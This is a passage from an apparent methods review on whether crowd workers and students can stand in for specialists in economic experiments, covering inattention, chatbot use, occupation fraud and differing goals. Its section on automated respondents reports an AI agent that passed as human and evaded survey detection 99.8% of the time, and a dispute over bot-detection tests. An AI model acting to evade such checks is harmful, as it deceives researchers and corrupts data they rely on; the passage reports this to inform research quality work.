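Researchers could attract more farmers by paying everyone a fixed sum, but everyone's choices would then be hypothetical. A better compromise might be to pay every participant a modest amount that depends partly on their decisions, involve farmers in the design and send them the results. Researchers could also offer a much higher fee to some farmers, chosen at random. If the farmers who join only for the higher fee respond to the policy as the others do, refusals are less likely to have distorted the result, although researchers still wouldn't know how farmers who refuse even the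 higher fee would respond.

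## Noise, inattention and AI-written answers among online participants

Some crowd workers click through an experiment without reading it. If crowd workers behave differently from specialists, the cause may therefore be careless answering rather than lay judgement. To tell which, researchers have to measure how many participants were paying attention.

Gupta and colleagues added two games with an obvious answer to the two prisoner's dilemmas they were studying. In one of the added games, both players earned $17 if both cooperated. A player who defected against a cooperating partner earned $16 and cut the partner's earnings to $12. If the partner defected, a player earned $12 by cooperating and $10 by defecting. Cooperation paid more whatever the partner did, and it raised the pair's total. Selfish and generous people should both choose it, so defecting suggests that a player was not thinking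 about the payoffs.

In the 2023 version of the paper, 37% of the MTurk workers defected in at least one of these two games, compared with 11% of the students in the laboratory. The true rates of inattention are higher, because someone who chooses at random will cooperate in both games a quarter of the time. Only three quarters of random choosers will make a visible mistake, so the laboratory's 10.8% implies that 14.4% of the students chose at random. The researchers also reversed the order of the options for about a third of participants, which showed that about 11% of the MTurk workers simply took the first option.

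The 2021 version put inattention at 60% on MTurk, 19% on Prolific and 14% in the laboratory. The 2023 version added students who took part over Zoom and MTurk workers approved by the recruitment company CloudResearch. The last column of the table below shows how much more often people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with the weaker temptation to cheat than in the one with the stronger temptation.

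| Participants | Number | Cost of each | Inattentive | Rise in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 74 | $22.08 | 14% | 12.2 points |
| Students over Zoom | 74 | $21.75 | 22% | 12.2 points |
| MTurk | 548 | $3.01 | 55% | slight fall |
| CloudResearch list | 541 | $3.23 | 16% | 7.4 points |
| Prolific | 385 | $4.36 | 18% | 1 point |

All the online participants in the table had passed a question about the instructions, so passing such a question does not guarantee attention afterwards.

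### What random answers do to an experiment

Suppose a warning raises spending on protection by an amount Δ among people who read it. People who answer at random spend the same on average with or without the warning. If they make up a share q of the sample, the average effect is

(1 − q) × Δ + q × 0 = (1 − q)Δ

The number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q)².

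| Share answering at random | Effect that remains | Sample grows by a factor of | Needed per group if the true d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 63 |
| 14% | 86% | 1.35 | 85 |
| 19% | 81% | 1.52 | 96 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.25 | 392 |

These figures assume that random answers vary about as much as considered ones. Random answers usually vary more when the answer scale is wide, which raises the figures further.

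The same factors can be used to calculate the cost of the information participants provide. An MTurk worker cost $3.01, but as much information as one attentive person would provide cost $18.80. That amount of information cost $6.65 on Prolific and about $30 in the laboratory. Gupta and colleagues calculated that, if inattention were the only problem, their main test would need a budget of $660 on Prolific, $1,830 on MTurk and $2,940 in the laboratory. These budgets are in nearly the same proportions as the costs per attentive person.

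Random answers also move a group's average towards the middle of the scale. If attentive people average μ and random answers average m, the group averages

(1 − q)μ + qm

Suppose participants can spend between $0 and $10 on protection, and both specialists and attentive crowd workers spend $2. If 60% of the crowd workers answer at random, averaging $5, the average for all crowd workers will be 0.4 × $2 + 0.6 × $5 = $3.80. A researcher would conclude that lay people are more cautious than specialists, although the attentive crowd workers spent the same amount as the specialists. If the specialists instead spent $3.80, the same random answers would make the two groups look identical and hide the $1.80 difference between specialists and attentive crowd workers.

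Even modest inattention can make rare choices look much more common than they are. If 2% of attentive participants would pick the reckless option out of two, but 19% of the sample answers at random, about 11% of the sample will pick it.

Specialists can be careless too. In the lottery survey that followed the farm disease game, 17 pork professionals switched more than once, but only four MTurk workers did. Someone answering all ten questions at random would switch more than once about 98% of the time, so few of those MTurk workers can have answered at random. The 60% rate from a later experiment therefore does not apply to them. Researchers who compare specialists with crowd workers could give both groups a game with an obvious answer, estimate q for each group, and use the formula above to calculate the averages for attentive participants.

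### Attentive participants who hardly respond

In the 2021 version, the laboratory did better than MTurk and Prolific because only its students responded to the change in temptation. On inattention and cost alone, both platforms should have done better than the laboratory.

Inattention cannot explain that difference. Earlier laboratory results implied that cooperation would rise by about 17 percentage points. The 2021 text gives this as 14, but its cooperation rates of 48% and 65% differ by 17. With 18% of Prolific participants answering at random, cooperation should still have risen by about 14 points, but it rose by only one.

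Lower stakes may be part of the reason. Gupta and colleagues paid every student for one of the four games, but did the same for only one in ten pairs of online participants. In the dilemma with the stronger temptation, cheating a cooperative partner brought an extra $7, which had an expected value of $1.75 for a student and about 18 cents for an online participant. However, the CloudResearch participants responded more than those on Prolific despite facing the same low stakes, so stakes are not the whole explanation.

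With the CloudResearch list included, the laboratory no longer ranked first. The list's participants responded less than the students did, but the same money recruited seven times as many of them. The difference in response between the two groups is also uncertain, because the laboratory's 12.2-point response amounts to nine additional cooperators among 74 students, and the published figures imply a 95% interval from about 0 to 25 points.

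Inattention varied greatly between groups of MTurk workers. Of the 548 workers in the unfiltered sample, 162 happened to be on CloudResearch's approved list, and about 19% of those were inattentive, which implies a rate of roughly 71% among the rest. Two studies of "MTurk workers" could therefore have drawn on very different people. The list no longer helps, because it consisted of MTurk workers and MTurk has closed.

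A follow-up study used a much larger contrast in temptation. Laboratory data predicted that cooperation would change by 48 points, but it changed by about 26 among participants on both Prolific and the CloudResearch list. Online experiments can therefore show the direction of a strong effect while understating its size, at least in social dilemmas.

### Students, a representative sample and MTurk workers

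In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv measured noise by asking participants two similar versions of a question and comparing the answers. If the answers to the two versions have a correlation of 0.6, noise accounts for 40% of the variation in them. The 2018 working paper covers 819 students at the California Institute of Technology, 1,001 people from a sample representative of US adults in age, income and gender, and 995 MTurk workers.

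| Measure | Representative sample | MTurk | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 39 | 26 | 14 |
| Tokens put into a risky project, out of 100 | 46 | 44 | 59 |
| Defected in a prisoner's dilemma | 46% | 57% | 68% |
| Noise in giving | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| Noise in risky projects | 59% | 47% | 43% |

The MTurk workers were only slightly noisier than the students, and less noisy than the representative sample on both measures. This is hard to reconcile with an inattention rate of 55 to 60%, since random answers to the giving questions at that rate would have produced far more noise than 18%. The dates may explain the discrepancy, as Snowberg and Yariv surveyed MTurk workers in spring 2016, and Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the quality of MTurk data fell shortly before the pandemic.

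Average choices differed a lot between the samples, but the relationships between choices were more alike. Snowberg and Yariv examined 55 correlations, such as whether people who take more risks also give more away. All three samples agreed on 23 of them, and two samples showed significant correlations in opposite directions on only four. The other 28 were significant in at least one sample but not in another.

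Noise alone can produce that last pattern. If noise accounts for shares e₁ and e₂ of the variation in two measures, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √((1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)). With the noise levels in the table, a true correlation of 0.30 between giving and risk-taking would appear as 0.21 among students, 0.20 on MTurk and 0.15 in the representative sample. A researcher could easily mistake the 0.15 for evidence that ordinary people's preferences are less connected than students'.

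Ellis, Savchenko and Messer (2025), in *Is a non-representative convenience sample of adults good enough?*, compared two field experiments with 860 adults in total and found no meaningful differences in the main behaviours. If the two samples were equally large, the comparison could reliably detect differences of about 0.19 standard deviations, much smaller than most studies of specialists can detect. But the convenience sample took part in person and the representative one online, so the samples differed in setting as well as in people. The result supports using easily recruited adults in place of the general public, but has little bearing on whether either can replace specialists.

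### Participants who ask a chatbot

Before ChatGPT became public in November 2022, researchers had collected the data for the main comparisons of specialists with lay people: the security lotteries, the German investment advice, the fertiliser game, the farm disease game, the Swedish finance study, the six tasks for German farmers and the Japanese forecasts. Snowberg and Yariv's surveys are even older. Chatbots therefore cannot explain the gaps in those studies, but they could affect any attempt to repeat them.

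The best measurement comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which covers three studies with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. The researchers compared what participants typed with what they submitted. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted text they had apparently not written themselves. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others.

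In the researchers' simulations, cheating at this rate can shrink effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. The formula for random answers gives 9% and 21%. The cheaters' unusually high scores may explain the difference, since they add variation as well as diluting the effect.

Far more people admit to having used a chatbot at some point. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used one to answer survey questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This is compatible with the lower figure because someone who has done it once does not do it in every study.

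Both concern written answers, while most economic experiments ask for a number or a choice. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 AI models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort. Average accuracy ranged from 100% on sums to 25% on small Sudoku puzzles. The two most accurate models solved 82.5% of the problems overall. At that accuracy and 25 cents per correct answer, 20 attempts would earn a participant about $4.13 and cost about 20 cents in model fees. Newer models nearly always did better than older ones of the same type, so tasks that were still difficult for AI in spring 2026 offer little lasting protection.

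This shows what the models can do, not how many participants use them. Where participants do, the damage could be serious. Promising the models money did not change their accuracy. A researcher who raised pay to test whether people work harder would therefore find no response among participants who had handed the task to a model, even though their results looked excellent.

Chatbots can also make lay people look like specialists. In the lottery with a 5% chance of losing $50, the Royal Holloway students offered $9.97 on average to avoid it and the security professionals $6.71. Suppose 30% of a new lay sample asked a chatbot and entered the expected loss, $2.50. If the others answered as the students did, the average would be

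0.7 × 9.97 + 0.3 × 2.50 ≈ $7.73

More than two-thirds of the gap would disappear. A check for careless answers would not reveal the problem, because these answers would be sensible and consistent.

MTurk and Prolific both prohibited using AI to complete studies, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Asking participants not to use it also helps, as Stanford Graduate School of Business notes. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a trial registered in May, should provide more evidence on why participants use AI. It involves about 3,000 people and runs until the end of December 2026.

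### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also fill in a whole survey without a person reading it. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Researchers who use attention checks can therefore no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from an attentive person.

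How many AI agents take part in studies is a separate question from whether one can complete a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey from a link does not show that an agent can keep an account on a research platform for months without being noticed. They also complain that Westwood has not released the code. They have interests of their own, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

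*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, released in April 2026 by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The test flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk as possible AI agents, and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the MTurk cases looked more like scripted bots, because their answers were poor. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times as much as AI agents or chatbot use. Platforms that recruit their own participants did best, and were also the cheapest once the researchers counted only data of acceptable quality.

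Prolific paid for the study and supplied the test. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the test identified all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. The sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 2 or 3% for such agents. The 125 surveys came from only five agents, one of which Prolific had built, so agents designed to avoid detection might evade the test more often. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not given them access to the test.

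*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If agents always fail and humans online fail as rarely as people tested in person, agents would make up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst. But humans online may fail more often, because they are careless or ask a chatbot for help, so these estimates may be too high. The two studies also used different tests and may have covered different platforms, so they do not establish a general rate.

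Experts, too, can misread signs of automation. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that there were bots in their own Prolific data. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that the patterns they relied on could not establish this, though they still consider such studies vulnerable. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and answered surveys for money. Some of them bought MTurk accounts on Facebook.

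### Checking identity and checking occupation

Platforms have responded mainly by checking who their participants are. CloudResearch requires participants on its own platform, Connect, to submit a government identity document and a matching selfie. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists identity verification, more than 50 checks before a person can join, and a test for automated behaviour, introduced in February 2026. In *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), the company reports that this test was 100% accurate in internal testing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, points out that nobody has independently tested such defences against people trying to defeat them.

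An identity document does not show whether a participant has worked with pigs, so researchers who recruit specialists through a platform often have only the participants' word for it. Payment gives people a reason to claim experience they lack. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online data, told Retraction Watch that people have an incentive to take part in surveys even when they do not meet the criteria.

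False claims about occupation distort results most when the occupation is rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 participants, of whom 20 are pig farmers. If all 20 say so and just 1% of the others falsely say the same, the researcher will get about 120 people who claim to be pig farmers, only a sixth of them truthfully. The false claimants would shrink the measured gap between specialists and lay people, as the enthusiasts at the pork trade show may have done, so a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations would appear as 0.1. Detecting it would take about 1,570 people per group instead of 44, so the researcher would probably conclude, wrongly, that experience makes no difference.

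A quiz about the job used to offer some protection against people who falsely claimed to be specialists, but a participant at home can now put the questions to a chatbot. Outside records are more reliable. The Swedish researchers used official job codes, the Japanese team invited members of a professional association, and the security professionals came from a specialised degree course. Where such records cover only a few dozen people, a researcher could give the same task to those verified specialists, to lay participants and to the platform's self-declared specialists. If the self-declared specialists' average fell about halfway between those of the other two groups, perhaps only half of them were genuine.

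## When the two groups pursue different objectives

Two people can play the same game with different goals. In the farm disease game, one may want to earn as much as possible, while the other wants to keep the pigs healthy. In their 2019 preprint on the game, Clark and colleagues suggested that varied goals among the pork professionals, as well as the small sample, might explain why the study found no difference between them and MTurk workers. Their March 2020 paper keeps the point about the sample but omits the one about goals.

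Trinity and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used the idea to defend testing lay people in place of farmers. They argued that farmers have so many different objectives that a consistent bias is unlikely. This argument holds only if the objectives push farmers' choices in different directions. Concern for the animals and a good reputation with buyers are different objectives, but both are reasons to choose more protection, so together they would raise the average protection farmers choose.

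### Goals that cancel out

Mixed objectives can hide a difference between the groups only if they raise some specialists' ratings and lower others' by about the same amount. Suppose six crowd workers care only about pay and differ a little in how much risk they accept. Six specialists have the same attitudes to risk, but three also care about the animals, which raises their protection ratings by 0.6. The other three want to get back to the trade fair, which lowers theirs by 0.6.

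| Group | Protection ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, pay only | 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Specialists, mixed goals | 1.6, 0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 2.4, 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.68 |

The averages are identical, but the specialists' ratings are twice as spread out. In general, if half of a group moves up by δ and the other half moves down by δ, regardless of their attitudes to risk, the variance grows from s² to

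s² + δ²

If the professionals had mixed goals, their ratings should therefore vary more than the MTurk workers' ratings, but they varied slightly less. The standard deviation was 0.66 among professionals and 0.71 among MTurk workers. Adding goals that shifted ratings by 0.6 in each direction would raise the MTurk figure to 0.93. The professionals' ratings were not more extreme either. Both groups included someone with the highest possible rating of 2.5, and the lowest rating was 0.13 among professionals and 0.02 among MTurk workers.

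This is evidence against strongly mixed goals, but 50 people give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the ratio of the professionals' standard deviation to that of the MTurk workers is about 0.70 to 1.23. At the upper end, δ could be about 0.5, or half a level of protection in each direction.

The comparison also assumes that MTurk workers have no goals of their own. People who do online tasks for a living have a good reason to finish quickly, and an infection ends the round early. If some MTurk workers played carelessly to finish sooner, their ratings would also be more spread out, so the two groups could have similar spreads even if both had mixed goals.

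### Pay against a goal that people bring with them

A simple model shows when pay should outweigh such goals. Let m(a) be the game money that a participant expects from action a, x the real dollars paid for each game dollar, and μ how much the participant values a dollar. Let h(a) be how well the action serves a home-grown goal, such as healthy animals, reputation, rank or an early finish, and λ the weight of that goal. The participant chooses the action with the highest

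U(a) = μ × x × m(a) + λ × h(a)

If action A pays better and action B serves the goal better, the participant chooses A when

μ × x × [m(A) − m(B)] > λ × [h(B) − h(A)]

Participants therefore choose according to pay when the difference in real money is large, when they need the money, or when their goal does not distinguish between the actions. If pay and the goal favour the same action, researchers can learn nothing about the goal from the participant's choice.

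The amounts at stake in the farm game were small enough that other goals could affect players' choices. At an infection rate of 0.08, full protection costs a player about $950 more in expected game money than low protection, and lowers the chance of infection from 4.2% to 1.6%. At the professionals' exchange rate, $950 is about 8 cents. A player who cares about average earnings, but would give up about $3.05 to prevent one infection in the simulated herd, should therefore buy full protection. At the MTurk workers' exchange rate, $1.55 would be enough. Both groups played at an infection rate of 0.15, so these figures only illustrate the scale. At an infection rate of 0.3, full protection also paid best, so players who wanted to protect the animals and players who wanted to maximise earnings would make the same choice.

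The factor μ shows how much more a better-off group would have to earn for money to matter as much relative to other goals. If a dollar means a fifth as much to an executive as to a student, the executive needs five times the pay. The ratios researchers have chosen range from about two for the pork professionals to five for the Japanese analysts. In the oldest comparison that Fréchette lists, from 1964, Fouraker and colleagues paid General Electric sales staff and students at different rates but did not say how the rates related to the value of each group's time.

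### Wool buyers who did not wait

In Burns's auction, specialists earned less because of habits from work. Each of the nine bidders in a group had to buy two identical units of a good and paid a penalty for any unit they failed to buy. Burns included the penalty because real wool buyers take the duty to fill an order very seriously. The groups played 15 auctions over three weeks, and demand changed from week to week.

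Suppose the second unit is worth 100 to a buyer and the penalty for not buying it is 20. A buyer who pays 115 loses 15, which is better than losing 20 by going without. Bidding up to 120 is therefore reasonable for a buyer who has no other chance to buy. But prices fell during every session, and a buyer who waits and gets a later lot for 90 gains 10. The wool buyers bid up to the full value of the first unit and up to the value plus the penalty for the second. The students did much the same on the first day but then learned to hold back.

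The wool buyers' habit of ignoring price changes within a day explains this result better than a difference in objectives does. A different objective could produce the same result, since a buyer who fears an unfilled order more than the penalty warrants would find it worth paying extra to buy early. But most of the buyers had not noticed prices falling, so they could not have been deliberately paying extra for certainty.

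The evidence is thin because the experiment compares one market of wool buyers with one market of students. The members of each group bid against one another, so a single student who worked out the pattern early could have taught the others by example. When demand changed, both groups adjusted in the expected direction.

### Five times the pay for Chinese students

Fréchette considers the Chinese study of production targets the most serious attempt to control incentives across groups. In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu had participants play 36 games, switching between the roles of firm and central planner every six games. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low and chooses an output. The planner sees only the output and sets an easy or a tough target. If a highly productive firm chooses the output that is best for it in the short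 run, the planner can infer its productivity and sets a tough target. The firm can do better by producing as little as an unproductive firm, which economists call pooling.

Students on standard pay could expect 30 yuan (about $3.75) from a game in which firms pooled at the middle of the three output levels that theory allows. Students on high pay could expect 150 yuan, and the managers played for the same amounts as them. These were large sums, since an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month and most of the managers earned less than 2,000.

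The high-pay students faced the same sums as the managers. If students had much lower incomes, the standard-pay students may have been closer to the managers in how much the money mattered to them. A gap between the managers and both groups of students would therefore be hard to attribute to pay.

Higher pay made students acting as firms play more strategically at first, but by the end students at both pay levels behaved the same way. This suggests that they wanted the money all along and that higher pay made them think harder sooner. If they had been pursuing another goal, higher pay should have continued to make a difference. Pay had no effect on how students acted as planners.

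The wording of the task affected the managers more than the students. When the task used realistic terms instead of neutral ones, managers acting as firms pooled more often in the later games, and managers acting as planners distinguished more sharply between low and high outputs. The only effect on students was that those acting as planners at standard pay made fewer mistakes.

Realistic wording brought the managers closer to the best-paid strategy. If it had reminded them of a goal from work that conflicts with profit, such as meeting the plan honestly, it should have led them away from that strategy. The wording probably helped them recognise a situation they understood, which is a difference in knowledge rather than in objectives. But many highly productive firms in the experiment still revealed their productivity in the last 12 games, so recognising the situation was not enough for everyone.

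### Rank without money

Participants may want to rank highly for its own sake, so researchers can add rank as a goal without changing anyone's pay. Suppose an investor is 8 percentage points behind a rival with one period left, and the rival will earn 2%. A safe asset also returns 2%, while a risky one returns 2% on average, either gaining 12% or losing 8% with equal probability. The safe asset will leave the investor behind, but the risky one offers an even chance of finishing 2 points ahead. An investor who dislikes risk and cares only about money will choose the safe asset, while one who cares enough about finishing ahead will choose the risky one.

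Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, studied how rankings and tournament pay affected risk-taking among 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if their pay did not depend on it. They also took more risk in a tournament, where pay depended on rank. The students responded only to the tournament.

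The ranking effect among finance professionals appeared whether the instructions described investments or used abstract terms, and whether the returns went to the participants or to their families. The managers in China, by contrast, responded to realistic wording. The finance professionals seem to have wanted to outperform others whether or not the task looked like work.

In the 2016 version of the paper, with 204 professionals, the rankings were anonymous, so nobody could gain a reputation from them. Kirchler and colleagues concluded that professionals took more risk to maintain a positive self-image. Paying for rank did not increase their risk-taking further. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) separated this motive from status by publicly announcing winners or losers. It tested 330 professionals and 864 students, and found that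 publicity mattered little to the professionals because those who were behind were already taking more risk.

These studies are the clearest evidence in this field that specialists and non-specialists can have different objectives. A ranking without prizes changes neither what participants earn nor the odds of the investments, so knowing more about markets gives no obvious reason to respond to it. The lack of an effect among students is less certain, and rankings may have had a small effect on them too. Even if exactly half of the 432 students had seen a ranking, the comparison would have had 80% power only for effects of at least 0.27 standard deviations, and the students who were behind in the ranking were a smaller group still. The apparent difference between the groups also fits the Swedish finding that finance professionals describe themselves as more competitive, which may reflect the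 kind of people who choose finance as much as what they learn there.

If an experiment pays for returns and shows no rankings, fund managers and lay people may behave alike. If it does show rankings, the fund managers at the bottom may start to gamble while the lay people carry on as before. A researcher who uses lay people to study fund managers could easily miss this effect.

### Reminding bankers of their job

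In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to flip a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning flip could earn about $20, so lying could be worth up to $200. Half of the employees first answered questions about their job, and the others answered questions unrelated to work. The pay and the ranking stayed the same.

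Bank employees who had not been asked about their work reported winning 51.6% of the coin flips, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those who had been asked about it reported winning 58.2%, as if they had reported about one in six losing flips as wins. People from other industries did not become more dishonest when asked about their own jobs. Cohn and colleagues attributed the bankers' behaviour to the bank's business culture. In the model, the questions about work may have reduced the weight that bankers gave to honesty.

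The estimated difference of 6.6 percentage points was imprecise. Even if everyone within each half of the sample had been equally honest, so that their results differed only by luck, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 12 points.

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) gave the same task to 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia-Pacific. They found some dishonesty, but thinking about work did not significantly increase it. The larger sample should have had 80% power to detect an increase of roughly 4 points, so it would probably have revealed an effect as large as the original.

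Both studies could be right, because they covered different kinds of bank. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the institutions worried about what the study might find. Rahwan and colleagues therefore expect that only banks with a sound culture participated. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers test their employees.

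This problem also arises when farmers decline to take part, but here a whole firm can refuse on behalf of its staff. If people's goals in an experiment come from their employer, the original study sampled only one culture, however many bankers it tested. FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only that replication and records it as failed. The results give good reason not to assume that bankers in general become dishonest when they think about work, but they do not show that the original bank's employees were honest.

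A reminder can also affect what people expect others to do. Cohn and colleagues paid participants only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Under this rule, someone who expects others to cheat has a stronger reason to cheat too. Researchers can attribute the change in bankers' behaviour to their goals only after checking that the bankers' expectations of other people stayed the same.

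### Paying for choices between lotteries

If specialists and non-specialists take different risks because they pursue different objectives, the difference should depend on whether their choices earn them money. In *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of pay by giving four standard risk tasks to private investors at a large German bank, professional investors from several European countries, and students in Innsbruck. Half of each group made hypothetical choices for a flat fee. The other half received the same fee plus their earnings from one randomly chosen task. The fee was €12 for investors and €3 for students, and the stakes were also four times as high for investors.

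| Group | Participants | Smallest effect of pay detectable with 90% power (d) | Switched more than once in the lottery list | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | 821 | 0.23 | 23% | about 11% |
| Professional investors | 244 | 0.42 | about 7% | about 11% |
| Students | 415 | 0.32 | about 7% | under 3% |

Pay made no significant difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons (four tasks in three groups). The two exceptions were in the list of ten lottery pairs that the pork professionals also answered, where pay made the students and the professional investors more cautious, by 0.27 standard deviations in each group, or about half a lottery choice. With 12 comparisons, neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But the German farmers and students also became more cautious in the same task when their pay rose from low to medium, so the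 effect is probably real.

The professional investors took more risk than the private investors in all four tasks, with or without pay. In the investment task, for example, private investors put about 10% less into the risky project. This gap cannot come from one group caring more about the experiment's money, because it also appeared when no money depended on the choices.

Pay also did little to make people more careful. It had no significant effect on how many people dropped out or gave inconsistent answers in the lottery list, and hardly any effect on how long they spent on each decision. Inconsistency varied much more between groups than with pay, and among private investors it was more common in those with less education and financial knowledge. So higher pay alone would probably not have prevented the repeated switching among the pork professionals.

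The small effect of pay is what the model predicts for these tasks. Choosing between two lotteries does not help animals, please a customer or improve a rank, so h(a) is about the same for both options and there is little for pay to outweigh. Hackethal and colleagues point out that hypothetical choices exaggerate generosity, cooperation and patience, because people can look good without giving anything up. Their result therefore supports modest or even hypothetical stakes in lottery tasks, but not in a game where specialists have a professional reason to choose one option. It is also weak evidence about very high stakes, and the study could have missed a moderate effect among the professional investors.

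### Features of work that the game leaves out

Fréchette traces most gaps between professionals and students to features of the professionals' work that the experiment lacks. Some professionals, such as the wool buyers, behave as though those features were still there. Others, such as the Chinese managers, need a cue from their work to recognise the situation.

A feature missing from the experiment can also explain why specialists do no better than students. Dyer and Kagel interviewed the construction executives who fell for the winner's curse to find out why they were still successful in business. They learned that the construction industry is organised in ways that limit the damage from a bid that is too low. The executives had not needed to learn to correct for the curse themselves, and the experiment removed these protections.

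Other cases fit less well. Carpenter and Seki had Japanese shrimp fishermen play a game in which each person could contribute to a shared fund. Some worked on boats that pool all revenue and expenses, much as the game does, and others did not. If habits from work drove their behaviour, those who pooled should have contributed more. Both groups contributed more than students, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Contributions from those who pooled held up over repeated rounds while the others' declined, but this may be because cooperative people choose boats that share.

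The ranking experiments also differ from Fréchette's account in that the relevant feature of the professionals' work was present in the experiment, and the professionals responded to it more than the students did. In the risk tasks, no obvious missing feature explains why professional investors took more risk than private ones.

Fréchette's explanation also has a weakness. Every job has features that a short game leaves out, so a researcher who finds a gap can nearly always think of a missing feature that might have caused it. The interviews with wool buyers and construction executives make the explanation more credible in those cases, though people do not always know why they acted as they did. A better test is to add the missing feature and check whether the gap closes, as Cooper and colleagues did with wording. In a wool auction, for example, researchers could label every lot as the same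 quality. If the professionals then noticed the falling prices and waited, their habit of reading price differences as quality differences would be the cause of the gap.

### Telling goals from knowledge and beliefs

Specialists may want something different from the experiment, know more about how to get it, or expect different things to happen. Any of these can create a gap, and they can also cancel one another out. Suppose protection halves the chance of an infection that costs the player $2. Crowd workers believe the chance is 20%, so protection reduces it by 10 points and is worth

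0.10 × $2 = $0.20

Specialists believe the chance is only 10%, but an infection also upsets them as much as losing another $2 would. For them protection is worth

0.05 × ($2 + $2) = $0.20

Both groups would at first pay the same. If a government then announces that the true chance is 20%, the crowd workers do not change what they would pay, because they already believed this, but the specialists become willing to pay 40 cents. A study that compared only average spending would have found no difference between the groups and wrongly predicted that the announcement would not affect the specialists.

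Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one part of the experiment at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts when specialists initially choose differently from lay participants.

| Change to the experiment | Specialists have another goal | Specialists know more | Specialists have other beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise everyone's pay | Gap shrinks | Gap stays, unless higher pay makes lay people think harder | Gap stays |
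| Use words from the job | Specialists may earn less | Specialists earn more | Either, depending on whether the beliefs fit the game |
| Ask what participants expect | Same expectations, different choices | Same expectations, but lay people make more mistakes acting on them | Different expectations |
| Pay lay people for the specialists' goal | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Higher pay could shrink a gap by making participants concentrate more, as it seems to have done with the Chinese students, so researchers should also check whether participants make fewer mistakes. Job-related wording can both remind specialists of a goal and help them understand the task.

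Asking about beliefs is cheap, and researchers can pay for accuracy. In the farm game, a player could state the chance q that the farm will be infected by the end of the month and receive

$1 − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise. A player who believes the chance is 20% expects 84 cents from stating 20% and only 75 cents from stating 50%. Honest answers therefore pay best for anyone who cares about average earnings, although cautious people may shade their answers towards 50%.

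Researchers could test the role of objectives most directly by paying participants for a stated goal. For example, they could give crowd workers a bonus for every round in which their pigs stay healthy, and vary its size between groups. If crowd workers choose as specialists do at some bonus, its size estimates how much specialists value the goal. In the farm game, the two groups already chose similar protection on average, but the professionals bought more information about their neighbours, so it would be more useful to test whether a bonus closes that gap. If even a generous bonus for healthy pigs did not lead crowd workers to buy more information, concern for the animals probably would not explain why the professionals did.

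This design also works well when specialists are scarce. Raising pay for both groups means dividing perhaps fifty specialists between two pay levels, which is far too few people to compare the effect of pay across groups. With bonuses, only the crowd workers need several versions of the game, so all fifty specialists can play the original.
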